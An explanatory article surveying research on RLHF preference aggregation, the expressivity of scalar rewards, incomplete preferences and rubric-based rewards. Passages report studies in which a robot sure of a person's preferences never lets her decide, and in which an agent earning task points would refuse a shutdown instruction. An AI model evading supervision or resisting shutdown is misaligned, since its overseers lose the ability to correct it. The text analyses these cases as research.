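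Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley-Terry training, like training with a wide range of other loss functions, can reverse a unanimous preference if the reward is a weighted sum of features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a counterexample in which the reward model could have represented the majority's complete ranking of the responses, but training produced a different ranking.

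Complete agreement among annotators is probably rare, but Halpern and colleagues consider the failure important because every standard voting rule respects a unanimous preference. The failure also has a cause that elections don't share. A reward model uses the same features to score every response, which lets it score new ones but prevents it from setting each score independently.

### How much value can be lost

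Gölz and colleagues measure each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1. When a chatbot gives response A in the earlier example, the average value per person is 0.60, while the best available average is 0.94, or 1.57 times as high. They call the largest such ratio, over every possible population of users, a method's distortion. A method with a distortion of 1 would always do as well as possible.

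Some distortion is unavoidable if each annotator makes only one comparison. Suppose that β is 10 and that about 4.8 percent of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few people with a strong preference almost always pick the special response, and the many with a slight preference pick the other response just over half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison is an even split. The special response is worth five times as much as any other on average, but no method can identify it from the data.

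With many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, which is 5 in this example. If RLHF can move the language model without limit from its starting point, its worst-case distortion lies between about β and β²/4 when β is large. Nash learning, which doesn't reduce preferences to scores, achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion.

The guarantees get worse as β rises because the more reliably people choose, the less their choices reveal about how strongly they feel. These guarantees describe worst cases, so they do not show how much value a typical chatbot loses.

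RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to the original language model, as it normally does. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, which we can call ideal, decent and niche. With β at 10, we can use these numbers:

| | Value to one person in 5,000 | Value to everyone else | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Decent | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Niche | 1 | 0 | 0.0002 |

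Suppose the original model almost never produces the ideal response, and training cannot change it enough to make that response common. Training can then make only the decent or the niche response the usual answer. But almost all the comparisons in the data are against the ideal response. The niche response has a few enthusiasts, so it wins about 245 in a million of these comparisons, while the decent one wins about 223. The niche response therefore gets the higher score, and training makes it the usual answer, although the decent one is worth 500 times as much on average.

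In this case the gap grows exponentially with β. This growth depends on annotators spending nearly all their time on a response that the language model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how bad RLHF can be when comparisons come from responses the original model tends to produce.

The same formula ranks chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one below it. A model that is slightly better at most people's tasks could outrank one that is far better at a minority's. The ranking also depends on which models the site pairs most often, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

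### Small gaps and strong training

A fitted score can preserve some disagreement that later training removes. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, A's score is 0.41 higher than B's. In the simplest account of RLHF, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(k × score), then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The number k is higher when the developer puts more weight on the score and less on staying close to the original model.

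Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, and 60 percent of annotators prefer A. If k is 1, the trained model gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the annotators. If k is 10, it gives A 98 percent of the time and B only 2 percent, although 40 percent of annotators prefer B.

Strong training magnifies mistakes in the same way. In the colour example, red's score is only 0.31 higher than blue's. If k is 10 and the original model mentions both colours equally often, the trained model will say "red" about 21 times as often as "blue", although most people prefer blue. A developer who checked only the scores might dismiss the 0.31 gap as small.

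### Majority labels

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines why RLHF works so well in practice even though it fails many of the tests that voting theorists use. Part of the explanation it offers is that developers often record only one verdict for each pair of responses, either because only one person judged the pair or because the developers kept only the majority's choice.

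The proof about the Borda count still applies, but each response now wins either all or none of its comparisons with any given opponent, so its average depends only on how many opponents it beats. The Copeland rule ranks options in this way, by the number of majority contests they win. In the colour example, blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue comes first. If one option beats every other by a majority, the Copeland rule always ranks it first, a property called Condorcet consistency.

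The argument is more convincing for majority verdicts than for single annotators. Suppose that for each pair of colours, a developer asks one of the five people, chosen at random. Red beats both of the others 40 percent of the time, and blue beats both 36 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the recorded choices form a cycle, although each of the five has a consistent ranking. Xiao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the winner of the recorded choices comes first, but that winner is more often red than blue. If a reward model learns from many similar prompts, it pools the single choices again, which brings back the 60-40 splits and the Borda count.

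Recording the majority's choice avoids this problem but discards the size of the majority. A response that wins by 51 percent to 49 gets the same credit as one that everyone prefers. In the example of slight and strong preferences, A still beats B when people choose reliably. Three responses in a cycle still tie, since each beats one of the other two.

Ge and colleagues study reward models in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They show that using majority verdicts recovers the majority's ranking whenever that ranking exists and the model can represent it. But a method that uses only majority verdicts can still reverse a unanimous preference. The paper proposes a version of the Copeland rule that also takes account of which preferences are unanimous. This rule recovers the majority's ranking under the same conditions and never reverses a unanimous preference.

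Another option is to change how much each comparison counts. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, find that this kind of training can respect both unanimous and majority preferences with suitable weights in the Bradley-Terry loss. Without such weights, and under idealized data, they find that training respects unanimous preferences but can contradict the majority. This suggests that an uneven mix of comparisons, as in the example of detail and warmth, partly causes the reversal of unanimous preferences.

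### How RLHF differs from an election

Some of these tests may not suit reward models. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists several differences between elections and reward modeling. Voters can usually rank every candidate on a fixed list, but a chatbot can give endlessly many responses, and each annotator sees only a few of them. The annotators also may not represent the people who will use the chatbot. An election is held to choose a winner, whereas a reward model has to score responses that did not exist when the annotators made their choices.

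Dai and Fleisig conclude that some of the usual conditions have no clear meaning here. For example, the requirement that a majority's first choice must win is hard to apply when nobody has seen all the options. They also think strategic voting is less of a concern, since one annotator has little control over a score that covers so many responses. They adapt other conditions, such as unanimity. In their version, if everyone prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the reward model must score the preferred response higher by more than that margin, even if no annotator has seen either one.

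Disagreement can still do harm despite these differences. Dai and Fleisig complain that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on predicting preferences for new responses and neglected how to combine conflicting preferences. A reward model could predict the pooled choices perfectly and still leave a large minority with responses they dislike.

### How often cycles occur

Some public datasets have only two responses per prompt, so no cycle can form among the responses to a given prompt. But according to Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which makes cycles possible when different people rank the same responses.

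The chance of finding at least one cycle rises with the number of responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that with three annotators it approaches 100 percent. A large set contains many groups of three responses, so at least one cycle is likely even if few of the groups form one. Nine responses contain 84 such groups. If three annotators ranked the responses at random, about 6 percent of the groups would form cycles, so we would expect four or five. Real annotators agree more than random ones, which should make cycles rarer.

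*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a large dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, also tested whether three language models, all now superseded, were consistent when judging three answers to the same question. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama 4's in 12.2 percent and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3 percent. These cycles matter when developers use AI judges in place of human annotators. But each cycle occurs within a single judge's choices, as with the stamp collector who could be drained of money, so these rates do not measure how often the majority preferences of a group of people form a cycle.

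To measure that, researchers would need several people to compare the same three or more responses. Developers have little reason to pay for this, because getting a second opinion on every pair doubles the annotation cost.

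## Goals that a scalar reward cannot express

Even one person who knows exactly what she wants can have a goal that a reward of the usual kind cannot express. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number as its reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

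The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to make the hypothesis precise in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call it one of three dogmas that have shaped reinforcement learning.

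### Is one reward enough?

Sutton also co-wrote the best-known case for scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that intelligence itself can arise from maximizing a reward. For example, a squirrel that keeps its hunger low has to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. The program AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game of Go, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it discovered new opening moves.

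This claim is about the abilities that come from pursuing a goal, while the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. But Silver and colleagues also think rewards can represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and caution about risk. They prefer a general method to methods designed specifically for problems with several objectives, because a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

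In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a scalar reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also point out that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose a cleaning robot can score 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quietness, or 0 and 10, or 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always has a weighted sum of 4, and at least one of the extremes has a weighted sum of 5 or more. An owner who judges the robot by the lower of its two scores would choose the compromise.

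The lower score is itself a single number, so this example counts against weighted sums and not against every scalar. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, and the lower scores for parts of a day don't always add up to the lower score for the whole day. If the robot earns 4 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet in the morning, then 0 for cleanliness and 4 for quiet in the afternoon, its lower score is 0 in each half of the day but 4 for the whole day.

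Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, which gives one objective absolute priority over another. As with the vegetarian's menu, this is true when quantities vary continuously but not for a finite list of options. Their practical arguments, which don't depend on this claim, are that an agent that keeps separate scores can adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change and can report which objective it sacrificed.

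Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects and eventually builds a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which an AI consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Giving the agent a list of rewards would help only if someone thought to include whatever the pebble collecting displaces.

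### Two gates

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a simple goal that defeats the usual kind of reward. Suppose a security robot makes one patrol each morning and one each evening, and on each patrol it checks either the north gate or the south gate. Its owner wants it to check both gates every day, in either order. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, which here means the time of day and the gate. No such reward can make exactly the two acceptable schedules best:

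1. Suppose north-then-south is one of the best schedules. Then the north gate must earn at least as much as the south gate in the morning, or the robot could do better by switching. In the evening, the south gate must earn at least as much as the north gate.
2. Suppose south-then-north is also one of the best. By the same reasoning, the south gate must earn at least as much in the morning, and the north gate at least as much in the evening.
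3. The two gates therefore earn the same in the morning and the same in the evening. All four schedules have the same total, including the two that check one gate twice.

The owner could reward just one of the acceptable schedules, with a point for checking the north gate in the morning and a point for checking the south gate in the evening. On an ordinary day the robot would do what she wants. But suppose snow blocks the path to the north gate one morning and melts by noon. The robot checks the south gate instead, then checks it again in the evening because that earns a point, so nobody checks the north gate that day.

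Abel and colleagues prove that Markov rewards also cannot express some rankings of policies or of sequences of events. They tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and they failed more often when the policies in a set differed more from one another. People don't choose their goals at random, so these tests don't show how often Markov rewards fail to express real goals.

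If the designer knows the environment, an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues can find a reward that expresses the goal or determine that none exists. But even if a goal can be expressed by a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in both.

### Adding memory

The owner can solve the problem by having the robot's state record which gate it checked in the morning. She then gives the robot a point for checking the other gate in the evening. Both acceptable schedules earn a point, the other two earn nothing, and after a snowy morning the robot goes north.

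This adds only one state to the original two. But if the robot has to check ten gates once each, in any order, it must remember which gates it has already checked, and there are 1,024 possible combinations. If the order mattered too, there would be more than three million complete sequences. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

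Bowling and colleagues show that if memory is unlimited, a reward can express any goal that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The reward after each event is the change in the value of the history so far. But calculating that change can require a complete record of the history, which the agent and the person training it may both be unable to keep.

Designers can also state the goal in another form. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward machine, which adds a small memory that changes as events happen, can express the two-gate goal. So can linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "eventually check both gates". But temporal logic cannot express some goals that Markov rewards can.

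Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for any set of policies that don't use chance, some list of Markov rewards picks out exactly that set. In the patrol example, the robot could earn a north point for each check of the north gate and a south point for each check of the south gate. The acceptable schedules earn one of each, and the others earn two of one kind, so the owner can require at least one point of each kind per day. If she requires this only on average, a robot that tosses a coin before each patrol also passes, although it checks the same gate twice on half of all days.

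### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories and lotteries over them. They allow future rewards to count for less, with a discount that may depend on what has just happened. They proved that a Markov reward can then represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.

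The fifth axiom limits how any earlier event can change a preference between any two futures. The preference after the event must be as strong as the preference without it, multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1 that can depend on the event but not on the futures. An earlier event can therefore weaken or erase a preference, but it can't reverse one. The security robot's owner breaks this axiom, because she prefers an evening at the south gate after a morning at the north gate, and an evening at the north gate after a morning at the south gate.

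Wanting both gates checked is not irrational. The first four axioms are arguably conditions on reasonable preferences, but whether a preference satisfies the fifth depends on how much the state records, and adding memory to the state can be enough to satisfy it.

Caution about risk can violate the fifth axiom too. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it cares enough about avoiding variation, it should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that its total is always 1. It has to remember the first number to do this, so a scalar reward can represent its caution only if the state includes that number.

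Extra memory does not help with incomparable options, such as law and music for Nadia, because they violate completeness. Limits that are not open to trade can violate both continuity and independence. Suppose a company wants its drones to deliver as many parcels as possible, but their average noise must not exceed 50 units:

| Plan | Average parcels | Average noise | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
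| Quiet route | 6 | 50 | Yes |
| Loud route | 10 | 60 | No |
| Coin toss between the quiet route and staying home | 3 | 45 | Yes |
| Coin toss between the loud route and staying home | 5 | 50 | Yes |

The company prefers the quiet route to the loud one. Under the independence axiom, it should still prefer the quiet route when a coin toss might cancel whichever trip it chooses, but in that case it prefers the loud route.

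We can see why continuity fails by adding a third route, with 3 parcels and a noise of 50, that ranks between the other two. Continuity requires some mixture of the quiet and loud routes to be exactly as good as the third route. But any chance of taking the loud route pushes the average noise over the limit, which makes the mixture worse than the third route. With no chance of the loud route, the drone always takes the quiet route, which is better than the third.

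### Can an agent tell that a choice is hard?

An AI agent that chooses on Nadia's behalf would need to notice that she cannot rank her options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimize cannot notice this. Some add up their objectives with fixed weights, which always produces a winner or an exact tie.

Others list the Pareto-optimal options, those that no alternative beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Choosing between options on this list can be easy or hard. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, because the cake does better on one objective. Two options on the list may also be equally good.

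A record of a person's choices can leave out how she made them, so that information is lost before training begins. Wang imagines someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. She may have preferred Lisbon from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference only by thinking it over. A model trained on her choice gets the same data in all three cases.

Choices can reveal more if the data include slightly improved answers, as in the argument about Nadia's $1,000 raise. Suppose annotators split evenly between answers A and B, and 95 percent of them prefer an improved version of A to the original. If A and B have equal scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 95 percent will also prefer the improved version to B. If annotators instead split almost evenly between the improved version and B, then A and B were not simply equal. But annotators might find it easier to compare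 two similar answers, so this test does not distinguish incomparability from ignorance.

Wang suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights, which would work like Nadia's two totals. If the models disagree, the choice is hard. Wang's objection therefore applies to agents that rely on a single score or a Pareto list, not to every system built from optimizers.

Wang has not tested the proposal, and someone would have to decide which weights are reasonable. Reward models trained on too little data would also disagree with each other, so a developer would need to know whether a disagreement came from the weights or the data.

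### When a careful person looks careless

Forced choices can also make people look unreliable. If Nadia has to choose between law and music, and gives pay 60 percent of the weight on Monday but 40 percent on Tuesday, she will pick law on Monday and music on Tuesday. Both weightings may be reasonable, but a reward model with a single score treats one of her choices as a mistake.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that this could lead a robot to avoid human supervision. In their model, a robot that assists a person can act on its own judgment, do nothing or let her decide. If the robot is certain what she wants and believes she makes mistakes, it expects worse results on average if she decides, so it never lets her.

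In each of 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. When it relied on a single best estimate of those preferences, it never let her decide.

The danger depends on both the forced choices and the robot's certainty. A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty may still defer. Benavoli and colleagues recommend both uncertainty and incomplete preferences. In their model, if a rational person can say that she cannot compare two options, no alternative is better than letting her decide. But this does not guarantee that the robot will defer, because it may also be unable to rank its own actions.

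### Priorities that no amount can outweigh

Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. A non-Archimedean utility allows one kind of gain to outweigh any amount of another. Benavoli and colleagues apply this idea to designing a useful AI agent that obeys an instruction to shut down.

Suppose each task is worth up to 10 points and obeying is worth 100. The agent will obey if it has one task left, but with 11 tasks left it could earn up to 110 points by refusing. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed for refusing to score higher. An infinite bonus would give every obedient plan the same score, because infinity plus 3 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so the agent would have no reason to choose a good plan over a bad one.

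Benavoli and colleagues use a list of two numbers instead. The first is 1 if the agent follows the instruction to shut down or stay on, and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the value of its tasks, which matters only when the first numbers are equal. This ranking is complete, but it violates continuity. If the number and value of tasks had known limits, a large enough bonus for following the instruction, added to a single reward, would have the same effect.

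A right not to be exposed to any risk would rule out most cars. Similarly, Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent that puts "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to drive out for coffee. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as a pilot can take over from an autopilot. But an agent that ranked its plans first by their chance of obeying the instruction would abandon any task to increase that chance even slightly.

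### An agent has to do something

An agent's choice need not imply a ranking. Defenders of scalar reward can argue that it does, since an agent always makes some choice, even if it is to do nothing. But Benavoli and colleagues point to evidence that people often choose in two stages, first rejecting every option that is worse than some other option, then using a second criterion, or chance, to pick from the rest. They need not have ranked the option they pick above the others left after the first stage.

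The reply is correct about some agents of this kind. Suppose an agent rejects any career that is worse than another on both of Nadia's totals, then picks the remaining career with the highest average. It will choose exactly as if it had used the average from the start. The first stage changes its behaviour only if the agent handles unranked options some other way than by comparing averages, for example by asking Nadia.

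Whether an agent should ask depends on how much time it has and what is at stake. Wang accepts that a self-driving car cannot ask its passengers to make every hard choice, and that picking arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona is fine. An agent choosing a career for Nadia has time to ask, but a score that doesn't show that the choice is hard removes its reason to ask.

### Letting annotators call a tie

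Developers can collect some of this information by letting annotators decline to pick a winner. For a small check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of responses and could answer "A", "B" or "Tie". But they would have had to choose "Tie" both when they found two responses equally good and when they could not compare them.

Other developers discard ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares legal answers on four criteria in strict order: whether the response rightly answers or declines, faithfulness to the source documents, correctness, and completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differ decides which is preferred. This rule produced a preference in 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons, and the developers discarded the other two thirds as ties. A reward model could have learned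 from those ties which answers deserve similar scores.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows how to use ties when training a language model directly on preferences. It adapts two older formulas that give ties their own probability. With one setting of the Rao-Kupper formula, two responses with equal scores tie 46 percent of the time and each wins 27 percent. If one response scores 3 points higher, it wins 88 percent of the time and ties 10 percent.

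*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a similar approach, though without real human-labelled data containing ties, which it describes as expensive and slow to collect. Both approaches take a tie as a sign that two scores are close, so they treat the responses as roughly equal even if annotators called a tie because they could not compare them.

A separate "cannot compare" button would avoid this, but Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic problem that annotators sometimes answer without having any underlying preference.

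Benavoli and colleagues tested another approach with a simulated person who could keep both options when neither was better on both of two hidden scores. From 100 choices among 60 options, their program recovered two scores that accounted for the choices. The researchers had set the number of scores at two, so the program did not have to work it out.

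## Feedback split into criteria: separate scores, rubrics and checklists

When an annotator picks one response or calls a tie, the data do not show why. Annotators and AI judges can also rate several qualities separately, mark incorrect passages, or answer a list of yes-or-no questions (a checklist or rubric). Each method records some of the reasons for a judgment, which a majority verdict alone leaves out.

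For the *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), some 200 annotators rated about 37,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards* (2023), Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the faulty passages in an answer and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. If one sentence in ten contains a false date, training can then penalize that sentence, whereas a low score for the whole answer also counts against the nine good ones. Safe RLHF (2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harm, then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping estimated harm below a limit.

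Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) returned to comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asking people which of two responses was better, by how much, and why. For each of about 40,000 pairs, three to five people rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. The resulting number reflects how strong the preference was but leaves out the explanations and most of the disagreement.

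Reward models trained on these data scored 82.4 and 73.7 percent on two tests of whether a reward model can recognize the better response, about 10 points above the previous best. The dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so the gain cannot be credited to the graded scale alone. Annotators may also interpret the scale differently. Those from one contractor mostly chose "better", while those from another, who judged the multilingual pairs, gave ratings clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

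### Checklists as rewards

Checklists are easy to use on a large scale because AI models can both write and apply them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with dangerously acidic blood, where the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150, to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric awards five points for applying the formula, five for recommending about 150 units, four for explaining why doctors give only part of the full amount, and fewer for minor details.

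Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion and a formula took the weighted average. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall. Compared with the main baseline, a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, rubrics raised results by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring criteria from physicians, and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

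GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This objection applies less to the science test, which has fixed answers, but the gain there was much smaller.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to 130,000 instructions from real users. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, looked at responses of varying quality and listed the ways they could fail. It then scored new responses on each item, with help from small programs for items such as "contains three commas". A weighted average of the scores picked the better of two responses, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from these choices. The researchers also trained the same small model using the same judge without a checklist, and using Skywork, a leading reward model:

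| Source of feedback | FollowBench: all constraints met | InFoBench: requirements met | Arena-Hard: wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4% | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3% | 76.1% | 51.0% |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5% | 82.0% | 55.1% |
| Checklist | 75.3% | 84.1% | 54.6% |

The title overstates the result a little, since Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, another test of general helpfulness. Skywork was also better at predicting which response people had marked as better. On safety questions it was right 93 percent of the time, against 71 percent for checklists. So a method can predict preferences less accurately and still give more useful feedback for following detailed instructions.

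### More information or a cleaner signal?

Checklists might help by preserving information that a single score would drop, or just by making the judge more reliable because it has easier questions to answer. In the second case, the benefit would remain even if the developer kept only the final number.

The checklist experiment supports the second explanation, because the same judge did worse without a checklist. One prompt was a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist item on whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct one 95 and the garbled one 0.

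Gunjal and colleagues ran a series of comparisons that allow a rough estimate of each effect. In all of them, the judge ended by giving one score per response:

| What the judge had besides the question and response | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that GPT-4o-mini wrote without a reference answer | 32.7% |
| A rubric that o3-mini wrote without a reference answer | 32.4% |
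| A rubric that o3-mini wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so the rise from 23.9 to 32.7 percent required no outside knowledge. It seems to have come from deciding what to look for before scoring. Access to a reference answer, which does add information, improved o3-mini's rubrics by a further 3.5 points. But HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, which may favour any model trained on them.

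*ARES* (2026) found a similar pattern using the same training data for each comparison. The average result was 49.5 when the judge had no rubric, 51.8 with one general rubric for all questions, and 52.7 with a rubric for each question. The general rubric thus produced about 70 percent of the gain from question-specific rubrics, despite containing nothing about the particular question.

The information given to the rubric writer matters more in some settings. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a "student" model learned from the answers of a stronger "teacher". Generic rubrics led to a score of 60.8. The score was 61.4 when the rubric writer saw only the teacher's answers, 62.3 when it saw only the student's, and 65.0 in the full system, which used both. Seeing both sets of answers lets the writer base criteria on what the student is missing.

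Splitting a judgment into criteria can also lose information. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. The researchers had told the AI model to produce excellent, good or intermediate work, so they knew the intended order. On some tasks the lawyers filled in expert-written rubrics, and on others they picked the better of two documents. The average correlation between the intended order and the lawyers' order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. A comparison took about two minutes, and a rubric took nearly five.

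When the researchers compared documents of different quality on individual criteria, about three quarters of the results were ties. Experienced lawyers may recognize persuasive force or good judgment that no criterion describes. But the better documents were also longer. In a follow-up that reversed which document was longer, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length. Some of that preference may be legitimate, since careful legal analysis takes space. Rubrics can also show a lawyer which part of a document needs work, which this test does not measure.

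### The scores become one number again

Most systems that collect separate scores add them up before updating the language model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies each criterion's score by a weight and sums the results. Training then typically compares several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average totals more likely and the others less likely.

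Suppose four responses are scored on two criteria, worth one point each. The first response meets only criterion 1, the second and third meet only criterion 2, and the fourth meets neither. The first three all have a total of 1, so training rewards them equally. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that adding the scores first always erases differences of this kind.

*GDPO* (2026) adjusts the scores for each criterion before adding them, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The first response now gets 0.73, the second and third 0.42, and the fourth −1.58. The first gets the most because it met the criterion that the others missed. Each response still gets a single number, but that number reflects more of the original scores.

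*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving criteria equal weight does not give them equal influence. A judge may be very sure whether a response names a dose and less sure whether it is clear or polite. Suppose that meeting the first criterion raises the judge's score by 10 points on average, and meeting either of the others raises it by 2. A response that only names a dose then beats one that is clear and polite but names no dose, by 10 points to 4.

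Rescaling the scores so that each criterion counts equally can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this, using the correct answers to set the scale, the share of groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75 to 70 percent. Stretching the scores on a criterion that the judge assesses poorly also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how much any one criterion could separate two responses.

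Developers also have to decide how much weight to give each criterion, and the evidence that their choices help is weak. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels marking criteria as essential, important or optional, the trained model's score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 percent.

### Sums, minimums and limits

No choice of weights can fix some problems. The cleaning robot's owner could not use a weighted sum to select the balanced option, and the same is true of an answer that is moderately accurate and moderately clear:

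| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Average | Lowest score | Average, if both scores are at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but unreadable | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Rejected |
| Readable but wrong | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Rejected |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Very clear, barely accurate | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 |

On a graph of the first three answers, the balanced one lies below the straight line between the two extremes, so no weighted sum can make it the unique winner. A balanced answer scoring 6 and 6 would lie above the line and win with equal weights.

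Ranking answers by their lowest score selects the balanced one. A constraint, such as requiring at least 3 on both criteria, also rules out the two extremes. The two rules differ on the fourth answer. Under the minimum rule, the balanced answer still wins because its lowest score is 4, while the fourth answer's is 3. Under the constraint, both answers pass and the fourth wins on clarity. A minimum rule makes sense when the weakest quality determines how useful an answer is, and a constraint makes sense when every answer must meet a known standard.

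Either rule has to apply to each answer, not just on average. A model that alternated between the two extremes would average 5 on both criteria, although every answer would be useless.

Some recent reward systems include constraints. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, gives a penalty score to any dimension in which an agent breaks a strict rule. But it then averages the dimensions, so good scores on the others can offset the penalty unless it is large enough. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) accounts for criteria that depend on others. For example, clear instructions for taking a drug have little value if the answer names the wrong drug.

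### Same criteria, different arithmetic

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much the method of combining criteria matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured two things. Coverage was its HealthBench score on criteria specific to each case, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness was its score on other criteria, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These ask, for example, whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care. An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both:

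| How the reward combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with added grounds for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

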